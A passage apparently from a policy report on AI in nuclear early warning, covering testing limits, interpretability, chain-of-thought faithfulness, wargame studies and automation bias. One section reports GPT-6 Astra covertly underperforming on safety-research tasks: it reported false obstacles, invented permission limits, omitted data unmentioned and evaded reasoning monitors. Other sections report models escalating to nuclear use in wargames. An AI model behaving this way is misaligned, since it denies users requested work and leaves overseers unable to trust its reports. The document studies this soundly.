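Omissions are harder to catch. If the model leaves out the one report that contradicts the others, the summary contains no false sentence or bad citation. The analyst would find the gap only by reading the whole folder, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. A summary can also turn "possible launch preparations" into "launch preparations", an error that a hurried reader may overlook even with the original open.

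Saltini gives no error rate for any of these, and models have improved greatly since she wrote in February 2025. A low error rate on news articles or business documents would be weak evidence of how a model would perform in a nuclear crisis, because the reports it received would be terse, contradictory and partly false, and few models will have trained on anything similar.

### Why testing cannot easily settle the matter

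Developers could answer all these worries by testing a model until its failure rate was known. The difficulty is the number of tests. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

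This is where the "three times N" rule in the previous section comes from. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* counts 329 attempted orbital launches in 2025, the most in any year. If every one served as a test of whether a model detects a rocket, the work would take this long:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 329 launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 11 months |
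| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 91 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 9,100 years |

A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000. People had attempted about 7,400 orbital launches by late 2026, and Jonathan's Space Pages listed 29,825 known suborbital launches in mid-2025. A perfect record on all of them would only just support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 12,000.

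Military data help somewhat. If warning crews tracked 2,500 missile launches a year, which would fit the "thousands" in two years, they could collect 30,000 in twelve years. Harmless infrared events are even more common, so testers might rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 within a few years. They could learn much more about how often a model raises false alarms than about how often it misses an attack. Even the false-alarm tests would fall far short of demonstrating the rate of one in 100 million that a single system would need to match two independent sensors.

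The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but launches are often related. Iran's 300 missiles and drones flew on one night, in similar weather, past the same sensors. If the model's results on any two of them had a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction would count the 300 as about two independent trials. Detecting all of them would be useful evidence that the model is reliable, but much weaker evidence than 300 independent detections.

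Retraining makes the problem worse. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI often needs retraining when its environment changes, and the Defense Innovation Unit wants its planned engine to support it. But an old model's record may not carry over to its replacement. Among the 50 radar networks, chance differences in training were enough to produce very different results at an unfamiliar angle.

Simulated trials are quicker, but they would have understated the radar networks' error rate by a factor of more than three, since the networks were wrong on 6 per cent of simulated images and 21 per cent of real ones. Random trials measure how often a model fails on typical inputs, so the resulting error rate does not apply when an adversary is searching for the exceptional input on which the model fails.

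### Which failures are specific to neural networks?

Much of this applies to any warning software. Engineers who write rule-based software also have no recordings of a nuclear attack, and they face the same statistical limits on testing.

| Failure | In rule-based software | What neural networks add |
|---|---|---|
| Little real attack data | Engineers may set thresholds badly | The model may learn the simulator's flaws |
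| Unfamiliar inputs | A harmless event may satisfy the rules | Nobody can read the weights to see which events will cause trouble |
| Confident error | A fixed alarm level may be wrong | A score may look like a probability without being one |
| Tampering | An attacker may alter code or use decoys | An attacker may also corrupt the training data |
| False statements | A fixed message may contain wrong data | A language model may invent a plausible claim |
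| Limited testing | Rare failures may stay hidden | Retraining may change many answers at once |

Of these failures, only corrupted training data and invented claims require a model that learns. The others can also affect hand-written software, but the difference in degree can be large. Suppose a new missile's engine burned for only fifteen seconds. If the software had a rule requiring twenty seconds of heat, an engineer could read the rule and see that the software would miss the missile. With a neural network, the engineer would have to simulate the missile and hope that the simulation was accurate. When real trials are scarce, engineers can get evidence from reading the software that they can't get from testing.

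### Would a narrow classifier with physical checks be safe enough?

Supporters of AI in early warning can fairly reply that it doesn't require a chatbot. A narrow classifier does one job, other software can check its output against the laws of physics, and it could abstain when unsure. Even Saltini, who wants strict limits, thinks AI is most beneficial in narrow functions with backup and oversight built in.

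The physical checks are the strongest part of this reply. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes software that searches satellite data for leaks of gases such as methane. A machine-learning model first flags possible plumes, and a second program scores each one by how well the measured light fits the physics of the gas. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone. In two years of data, it found 157 methane leaks that earlier work had missed.

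The same approach suits missile warning. A rocket speeds up as it burns fuel, and after burnout a ballistic missile follows a predictable arc. Engineers can write readable rules that check for this motion, and those rules would reject many patches of sunlit cloud however confident the network was. They would not have prevented the 1995 alarm, because a real Norwegian rocket caused it. They could also reject a real attack if a new weapon manoeuvred in ways the rules did not allow.

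Letting the model abstain is a weaker safeguard. The satellite-image tests suggest that a model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain, and the single-image detectors would have made it abstain on most ordinary events. Disagreement between the network and a physical check, or between satellite and radar, is a more promising trigger. Someone must still handle the cases where the model abstains, probably within minutes, and those cases are likely to include an unusual attack.

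A narrow purpose does not make a network robust either. Some of the radar networks failed badly when the viewing angle changed, even though they were small and did only one job. In the cloud tests, satellite foundation models had a larger average calibration error than general image models (40 points against 24 at the middle level), but the two groups also differed in size and design. A narrow classifier is safer than a language model mainly because it cannot invent a diplomatic message and its output is simple enough to check.

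The safety of such a classifier therefore depends heavily on what happens after it makes a mistake. If it wrongly labels a missile as clutter but only adds labels to tracks, the older software will still display the missile, whereas a filter that deletes tracks would hide it.

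## Can AI models be explained well enough to be trusted here?

Officers are more likely to catch a model's mistake if they can check why the model gave its answer. This is the main argument for requiring explainable models. Saltini wrote in 2023 that understanding a model's reasons was crucial for both safety and trust in the system. Engineers can try to meet the requirement by building a model simple enough to read, attaching an explanation to an opaque model's output, or studying the network's internal parts. All three approaches work better for a launch classifier than for a language model. None yet makes a large network "entirely interpretable", which Saltini's strictest exit condition requires.

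### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that engineers need not sacrifice accuracy to get a readable model, although many people assume they must. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as a person's age or blood pressure, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

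Readable models can also help people find mistakes that don't show up in good test scores. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying and rated those with asthma as lower risk. Fewer asthmatic patients did die, because hospitals treated them so intensively, but a doctor who used the model to decide who needed care might have sent them home. People could see this error and remove it. A neural network trained on the same records would probably have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

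A readable model needs no separate test of whether its explanation is faithful, because people read the same rules that the computer follows. But a model is readable only if people can follow its rules, and in practice they cannot follow a decision tree with 5,000 branches.

A launch classifier could work this way if its inputs were the duration, changing brightness and acceleration of a heat source. Extracting those quantities from raw infrared pixels is harder, but neural networks are very good at it. As a compromise, a network could find and measure the heat source, and readable rules could then classify it from the measurements. The network might still measure wrongly, but an officer could check a figure such as "burned for 94 seconds" against the recording. Nobody seems to have compared this design with a single neural network on missile-warning data in published work, so it is unclear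 how much less accurate it would be, if at all.

### Explanations added to an opaque model

The usual added explanation for an image classifier is a map of the pixels that mattered most. Some methods make the map by covering small patches of the image in turn and recording how far the score falls each time. Others calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

Rudin argues that any after-the-fact explanation of a neural network must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the network perfectly, people could use it in place of the network. An explanation that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know which cases those are. Maps that highlight the pixels a network relied on show where the evidence was in the image, but not what it was. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map for the label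 "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Maps of missile launches would probably have a similar problem. The hot spot is the most striking thing in the image whether it comes from a rocket or from sunlight on cloud, so a map that highlighted it would look convincing in both cases.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a basic test of these maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, destroying what it had learned. This should have drastically changed any faithful map. Some methods passed, but others, including the popular guided backpropagation method, produced maps that barely changed, apparently because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

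A more useful explanation would state a condition people can check, such as "the score would drop below the alarm level if the heat had lasted less than 40 seconds". Engineers could test this by shortening the recording and running the model again. But the explanation would identify only one thing the score depends on, and there could be many others.

The Defense Innovation Unit requires "transparent reasoning" from its planned missile-data engine but sets no test of whether the stated reasoning reflects how the engine reached its output. It treats the ability to validate a model on representative operational test cases as a "differentiator", which counts in a bidder's favour but is not required.

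### Does a language model's written reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether the record is faithful by adding something to the question that might sway the model. If the addition changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

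Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran such tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one, they gave the models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and gave plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. The influences the researchers tested lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

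In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length. They slipped hints into the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have not solved the problem. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in most of the cases tested, while its predecessor did so in fewer than one in five. OpenAI says its worrying results come largely from tests where researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and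 Sol* quotes the company's finding that Astra's November successor evades monitoring better in some tests. An intelligence analyst therefore cannot treat a model's written reasoning as a record of the computation that produced its answer.

In November 2026 OpenAI described behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that the company's researchers could not fully explain, even with the model's written reasoning. In August, staff using the model for safety research had noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. According to OpenAI's report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

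OpenAI measured the effect with pairs of coding tasks. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair was technically identical. The researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on AI capabilities.

| Runs included | Gap between capabilities and safety versions |
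|---|---|
| All runs (16% of checklist items completed against 10%) | 6 points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Astra's written reasoning often included a clue in the form of an ethical doubt, but rarely a description of what Astra was doing. OpenAI's researchers learned more by comparing matched tasks than by reading the reasoning.

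The researchers had less success finding the cause. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. In certain tests, one automated grader had scored covert underperformance above open refusal. One training dataset made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions, and the gap disappeared when the researchers subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset. But they could not establish that either the grader or the dataset was responsible. Their simplest explanation is excessive caution.

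OpenAI's researchers had Astra's weights and training history, and they published about eleven weeks after the first reports. NORAD's engineers reproduced their June 1980 fault in three days. The comparison is a little unfair, because Astra is a very large general model working on open-ended tasks, and a launch classifier has no ethical doubts. The Astra case is more relevant to a language model that briefs leaders. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra left part of the requested data out of an export and did not mention the omission in its summary. A request about nuclear targets could plausibly prompt the same caution, and a similar omission from an intelligence summary would be very hard to spot.

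### Looking inside the network

Researchers who study a network's internal parts hope to find out what each one does and how the parts combine. Single units, or neurons, are the obvious parts to study, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that translate the activity of many neurons into a longer list of "features", each ideally with one meaning. The results disappointed many people. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that practical tools built on the maps, such as lie detectors, generally did no better than simpler methods.

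Interest has since returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers could trace a model's calculations using about as few neurons as learned features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

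Cammarata's work on image models matters more for missile warning, because a launch classifier is also an image model. In the original InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, people could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it with modern changes to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons. If this carries over to infrared data, developers could make a small classifier much more interpretable through ordinary design choices.

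A description of a neuron is useful only if it predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions to a second model and asked it to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, an easier test than telling a real case from a near miss. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong outputs with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. This suggests that the descriptions capture much of what these neurons do when they fire strongly, but leave about a quarter of it unexplained.

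Work at Anthropic by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, supports part of Cammarata's case. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, so understanding one neuron explains only a small part of an answer.

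IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports the objection that it defines a single meaning too loosely. For example, researchers long described one neuron in InceptionV1 as responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Both descriptions fit the original pictures, but they imply different responses to a V-shaped flame. In a launch classifier, researchers might label a neuron "rocket plume" when it responded to any small source that brightened quickly, and they would discover the mistake only when an unfamiliar source appeared.

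Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless alone might do something dangerous in combination with another (summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*). *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describes a related obstacle. Parts of a network can be strongly connected even if they are never active together on normal data. These connections make the network harder to read, even if people understand the parts. They could also matter in a crisis, because an unusual attack might activate two such parts together for the first time, though Turner and colleagues did not test this.

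Researchers are already good at finding particular faults by examining a model's internals. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* used this approach to show that an image model partly relied on noodles to distinguish a wok from a frying pan. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture then fooled the model 45 per cent of the time. Developers could use similar methods to catch a launch classifier that relied on the smooth noise in simulated attacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing neurons before and after a model's final training helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Such a comparison might also reveal tampering if a clean earlier version existed. But finding one fault does not rule out others, and even if researchers could explain 97 per cent of the neurons in a network of a million, 30,000 would remain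 unexplained.

### What could an explanation add during an alert?

Warning teams have about three minutes before their first report, which is too little time to trace a model's neurons. But an officer could read a one-line explanation, such as "heat lasted 94 seconds and the source accelerated throughout", and compare it with the recording.

How much this helps depends on how often the stated reason also fits a false alarm. In the earlier illustration, an alarm from one sensor left the odds of a real attack at about 1 to 100. Suppose that the model's stated reason survives an officer's check in 95 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms:

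new odds = 1/100 × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 19/100, or about a 16 per cent chance of an attack

This check would multiply the odds that an alarm is real by 19, which is a real gain but much smaller than the factor of 9,900 from an independent second sensor. A pixel map that highlighted the bright spot every time would leave the odds unchanged, though it might create unjustified confidence. If officers dismissed every alarm that failed the check, they would remove 9,500 of the 10,000 false alarms in the illustration, but also 5 of the 99 real ones. A failed check should therefore prompt a closer look, not cancel the alarm.

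An explanation can also be faithful and still fail to expose a false alarm. If a model had received NORAD's test data in November 1979, it could have correctly listed the speed and path of 200 missiles as its reasons, because the data contained 200 missiles. In 1995, a model could have given good reasons for reporting a rocket off Norway. To recognize the false alarms, officers needed to know where the 1979 data had come from and that Norway had announced a launch, but neither fact was in the signal.

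Explanations are probably more useful before and after an alert than during one. Petrov distrusted the Soviet satellites partly because he knew their software well, and officers who had studied a model's typical mistakes could have the same advantage. After a false alarm, engineers need to know what went wrong before they can trust a repair. Officers and engineers would both have days or months, enough time for the slower methods of looking inside a network.

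### Does proven reliability matter more than explanation?

People often rely on things that work without knowing why. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Doctors had good evidence that both drugs worked. London thinks medical AI should also be judged by evidence that it works, and that demanding explanations could deprive patients of more accurate tools. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* similarly notes that people knew steam engines worked long before they knew how.

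This argument also carries weight in nuclear warning. Military officers cannot fully explain their own judgement, and in 1980 software that people could read still sent out false warnings of attack. A detector that raised ten times as many false alarms as another would not be safer just because people could understand how it worked.

Doctors can trust a drug they do not understand because many patients have the disease and researchers can count how many recover. A model for recognising a large nuclear attack cannot be tested this way, because no such attack has ever happened. Testers can count its false alarms on ordinary days, but they cannot measure how reliably it would detect a real attack.

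Knowing what a model has learned helps most where tests on real cases are impossible. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. It could have passed many tests on similar levels and then failed when someone moved the coin. A researcher who knew what it had learned could have predicted that failure without further tests. But the researcher would still have needed tests to find out how often the program failed in ordinary play, so explanation cannot replace testing.

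### Which standard could end a moratorium?

| Standard | What testers would have to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full interpretability | People can account for every step from the data to the alarm | Out of reach for large networks |
| Faithful reasons for each alarm | Changing a stated reason changes the answer, and changing irrelevant details does not | Testers can try only the changes they think of |
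| Tested reliability | The model makes few enough errors in realistic trials | Nobody can run trials on real nuclear attacks |

Full interpretability is a poor exit condition. Simple models could meet it now, and perhaps some small networks could before long, but it may keep getting harder to meet for large models. Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to read in one respect, because their neurons become more specialised. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" as models improve (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Both could be right, since knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing what the whole model can do. Full interpretability is also more than officers need, since they only have to know whether a particular alarm rests on good evidence.

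The most workable exit condition would mainly require faithful reasons for each alarm, with tested reliability as a second requirement. Testers could check the reasons by altering recordings of known launches. If a classifier gave a long burn as its reason, shortening the burn should lower the score by about as much as the explanation implied, while replacing the background noise should make little difference. By the usual rule, 300 such trials without a failure would support the claim that the stated reasons mislead in fewer than 1 in 100 cases of that kind. These tests need no real attack, and they resemble the matched tasks OpenAI used to measure Astra's underperformance. They would still miss any influence that nobody thought to vary, so developers should also search inside the network for unexpected cues.

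The standard should also cover dismissals, because a model that mistakes an attack for harmless heat raises no alarm and so produces no explanation. Officers could not read an explanation for every patch of sunlit cloud the network dismissed, but they could read one whenever it dismissed something the older rule-based software had flagged.

A classifier that passes its measurements to readable rules could plausibly meet this standard within a few years. Meeting it would be much harder for a language model that briefs leaders. Testers could delete the report that the model cites for a claim and see whether the claim disappears from the summary. They would have no comparable check for a report the model had left out, unless they already knew which reports mattered.

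## What happens when officers and leaders take advice from AI?

Governments usually answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will decide. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). Under such a promise, an AI model could advise on a launch but not order one. The promise protects against bad advice only if the person can recognise it in time. In experiments, people reject most wrong advice from AI, but they accept enough of it that human control is a weak safeguard on its own.

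### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models would advise by having them play national leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. Each model in turn controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The models tended to build up arms and escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

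In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), national-security experts and teams of experts simulated by AI models played the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Humans and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions but differed systematically on the others, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a discussion among the simulated players or only for the team's decisions. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.

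Both studies used models that are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

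At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets near the fighting, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows the share of games in which each model used these weapons or escalated further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
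| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike by one side, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is the result most relevant to nuclear warning. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. A nuclear alert always has a deadline, set by when the missiles would land. Developers who tested a model only without deadlines might wrongly conclude that it was cautious. The evidence is thin, because each model played only about a dozen games. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios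 may explain part of the change.

### How much of the escalation comes from the game?

Payne's instructions probably explain some of the aggression. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity "may not come again". In one game Claude cited that warning as its reason to press its advantage. Playing an aggressive leader on request is a different problem from giving aggressive advice to someone who asked for a neutral assessment.

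The game also had an accident rule, under which the software sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, never a milder one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. *LessWrong*'s *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this rule and its effect on headlines. Of the three full-scale nuclear wars in the tournament, Gemini chose one and the accident rule produced the other two. In those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, so its own choices were already extreme.

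Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a similar game and at first got very different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two AI-run nuclear states into a border crisis and let them set their own aims and write their own moves. The states found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which one side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its terms.

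League and Dawson suspect escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. They ran each version of the game only a few times and admit they cannot separate the effects of goals and free-form moves. More runs of the same game would not settle the question, since any bias in the game would recur in every run. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu of moves separately.

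Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, think the cause is the models' training data. Published nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since an instruction to win could prompt a model to draw on that literature.

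Small changes can also make models less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's wargame substantially reduced escalation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. These results are encouraging for developers who want a cautious model, but they also suggest that a staff officer could unintentionally change a model's recommendation about nuclear war, for example by using a different language.

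The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tests models in a role closer to an adviser's. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

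That 1.9 per cent looks very different from Payne's 95 per cent, but one figure counts answers and the other counts whole games. A model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon during a game. If it does so with probability p on each independent choice, the chance of at least one use in n choices is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of such games would include it. At 9 per cent per choice, 95 per cent of games would. This comparison is rough because choices within a game depend on each other, but it suggests that much of the apparent gap comes from counting nuclear use per choice in one case and per game in the other.

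The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem in an adviser than their average aggressiveness. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and at least four agreed 67 per cent of the time. Two answers to the same question would therefore differ between 29 and 43 per cent of the time. An officer who asked once would get a confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might have produced a different one. The advice also varied by country, with seven of the eight models recommending nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be sensible, given how few other options a weak state has, but the benchmark cannot show whether it is.

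These games are useful for exposing such weaknesses. Anyone buying a model for a planning staff could run them and reject a model whose advice changed with the language or the order of the options. But the games cannot show how often a deployed model would push a government towards nuclear war. A deployed model would have different instructions, access to secret reports and perhaps extra training, and newer models have replaced those that Payne tested. Most importantly, no human leader received the advice in these games. Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as evidence about how people would behave in a crisis.

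### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has been a concern in aviation and medicine for decades. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a national-security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

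Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

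In the earlier accidental-launch calculation, the risk reached its limit when operators missed only one false attack report in 100. At the cadets' rate of 8 in 100, the risk would be eight times the limit, and at the civilians' rate it would be eighteen times the limit. Warning officers might do better than the cadets, because they practise their task constantly and can consult other sensors. They might also do worse if they believed they had minutes to live. The experiment cannot show which is more likely, but it doesn't support assuming that people will catch 99 errors in 100.

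The cadets' better performance suggests, but does not prove, that training helps. Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to training. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. In the adjusted comparison, participants' scores for AI knowledge and experience did not predict whether they would accept wrong advice, so a course on how AI works may not explain the difference. The cadets may instead have learned to keep to their own judgement when they had reason to trust it.

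Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to civilians of the same age. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. In nuclear warning it could mislead officers, because a contractor can truthfully call a model extensively tested even though nobody has tested it on a real attack.

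A system's good performance can make its users careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a warning model correctly dismissed sunlight and tracked space launches every day for ten years, its operators would have good reason to trust it but little practice at overruling it.

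Explaining a model's output may not prevent misplaced trust. According to a review by Romeo and Conti, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, the designs that work best make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This favours a statement that officers can check, such as "heat lasted 94 seconds", over a pixel map. An interface could also have officers record their own judgement before it shows the model's, as the aircraft experiments did. Those experiments therefore probably understate how much people would rely on an AI if they saw its judgement first.

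The aircraft experiments also tested only one type of error, acting on wrong advice. They did not test whether people fail to act when the AI raises no alert. In an early warning system, that error would mean missing a real attack because the AI did not flag it.

### Too little trust, and trust in welcome answers

Too little trust in a system can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. More training in distrusting the system would not have helped the crew avoid this mistake.

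The West Point study probably overstates how often participants rejected correct advice from AI. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent, and that participants accepted wrong advice far less often. The paper describes the trials behind the rejection figures as ones in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, and counts 516 of them for the cadets. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives only about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the participant kept it, which is not a rejection of advice. Distrust may well be common, but this experiment does not show how common it is.

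People's trust in a system is not fixed. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a European Leadership Network crisis simulation in which groups of analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technologists faced the same nuclear scenario three times. The first round used only diplomacy, intelligence updates and discussion. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI warnings at points where bias could affect a decision.

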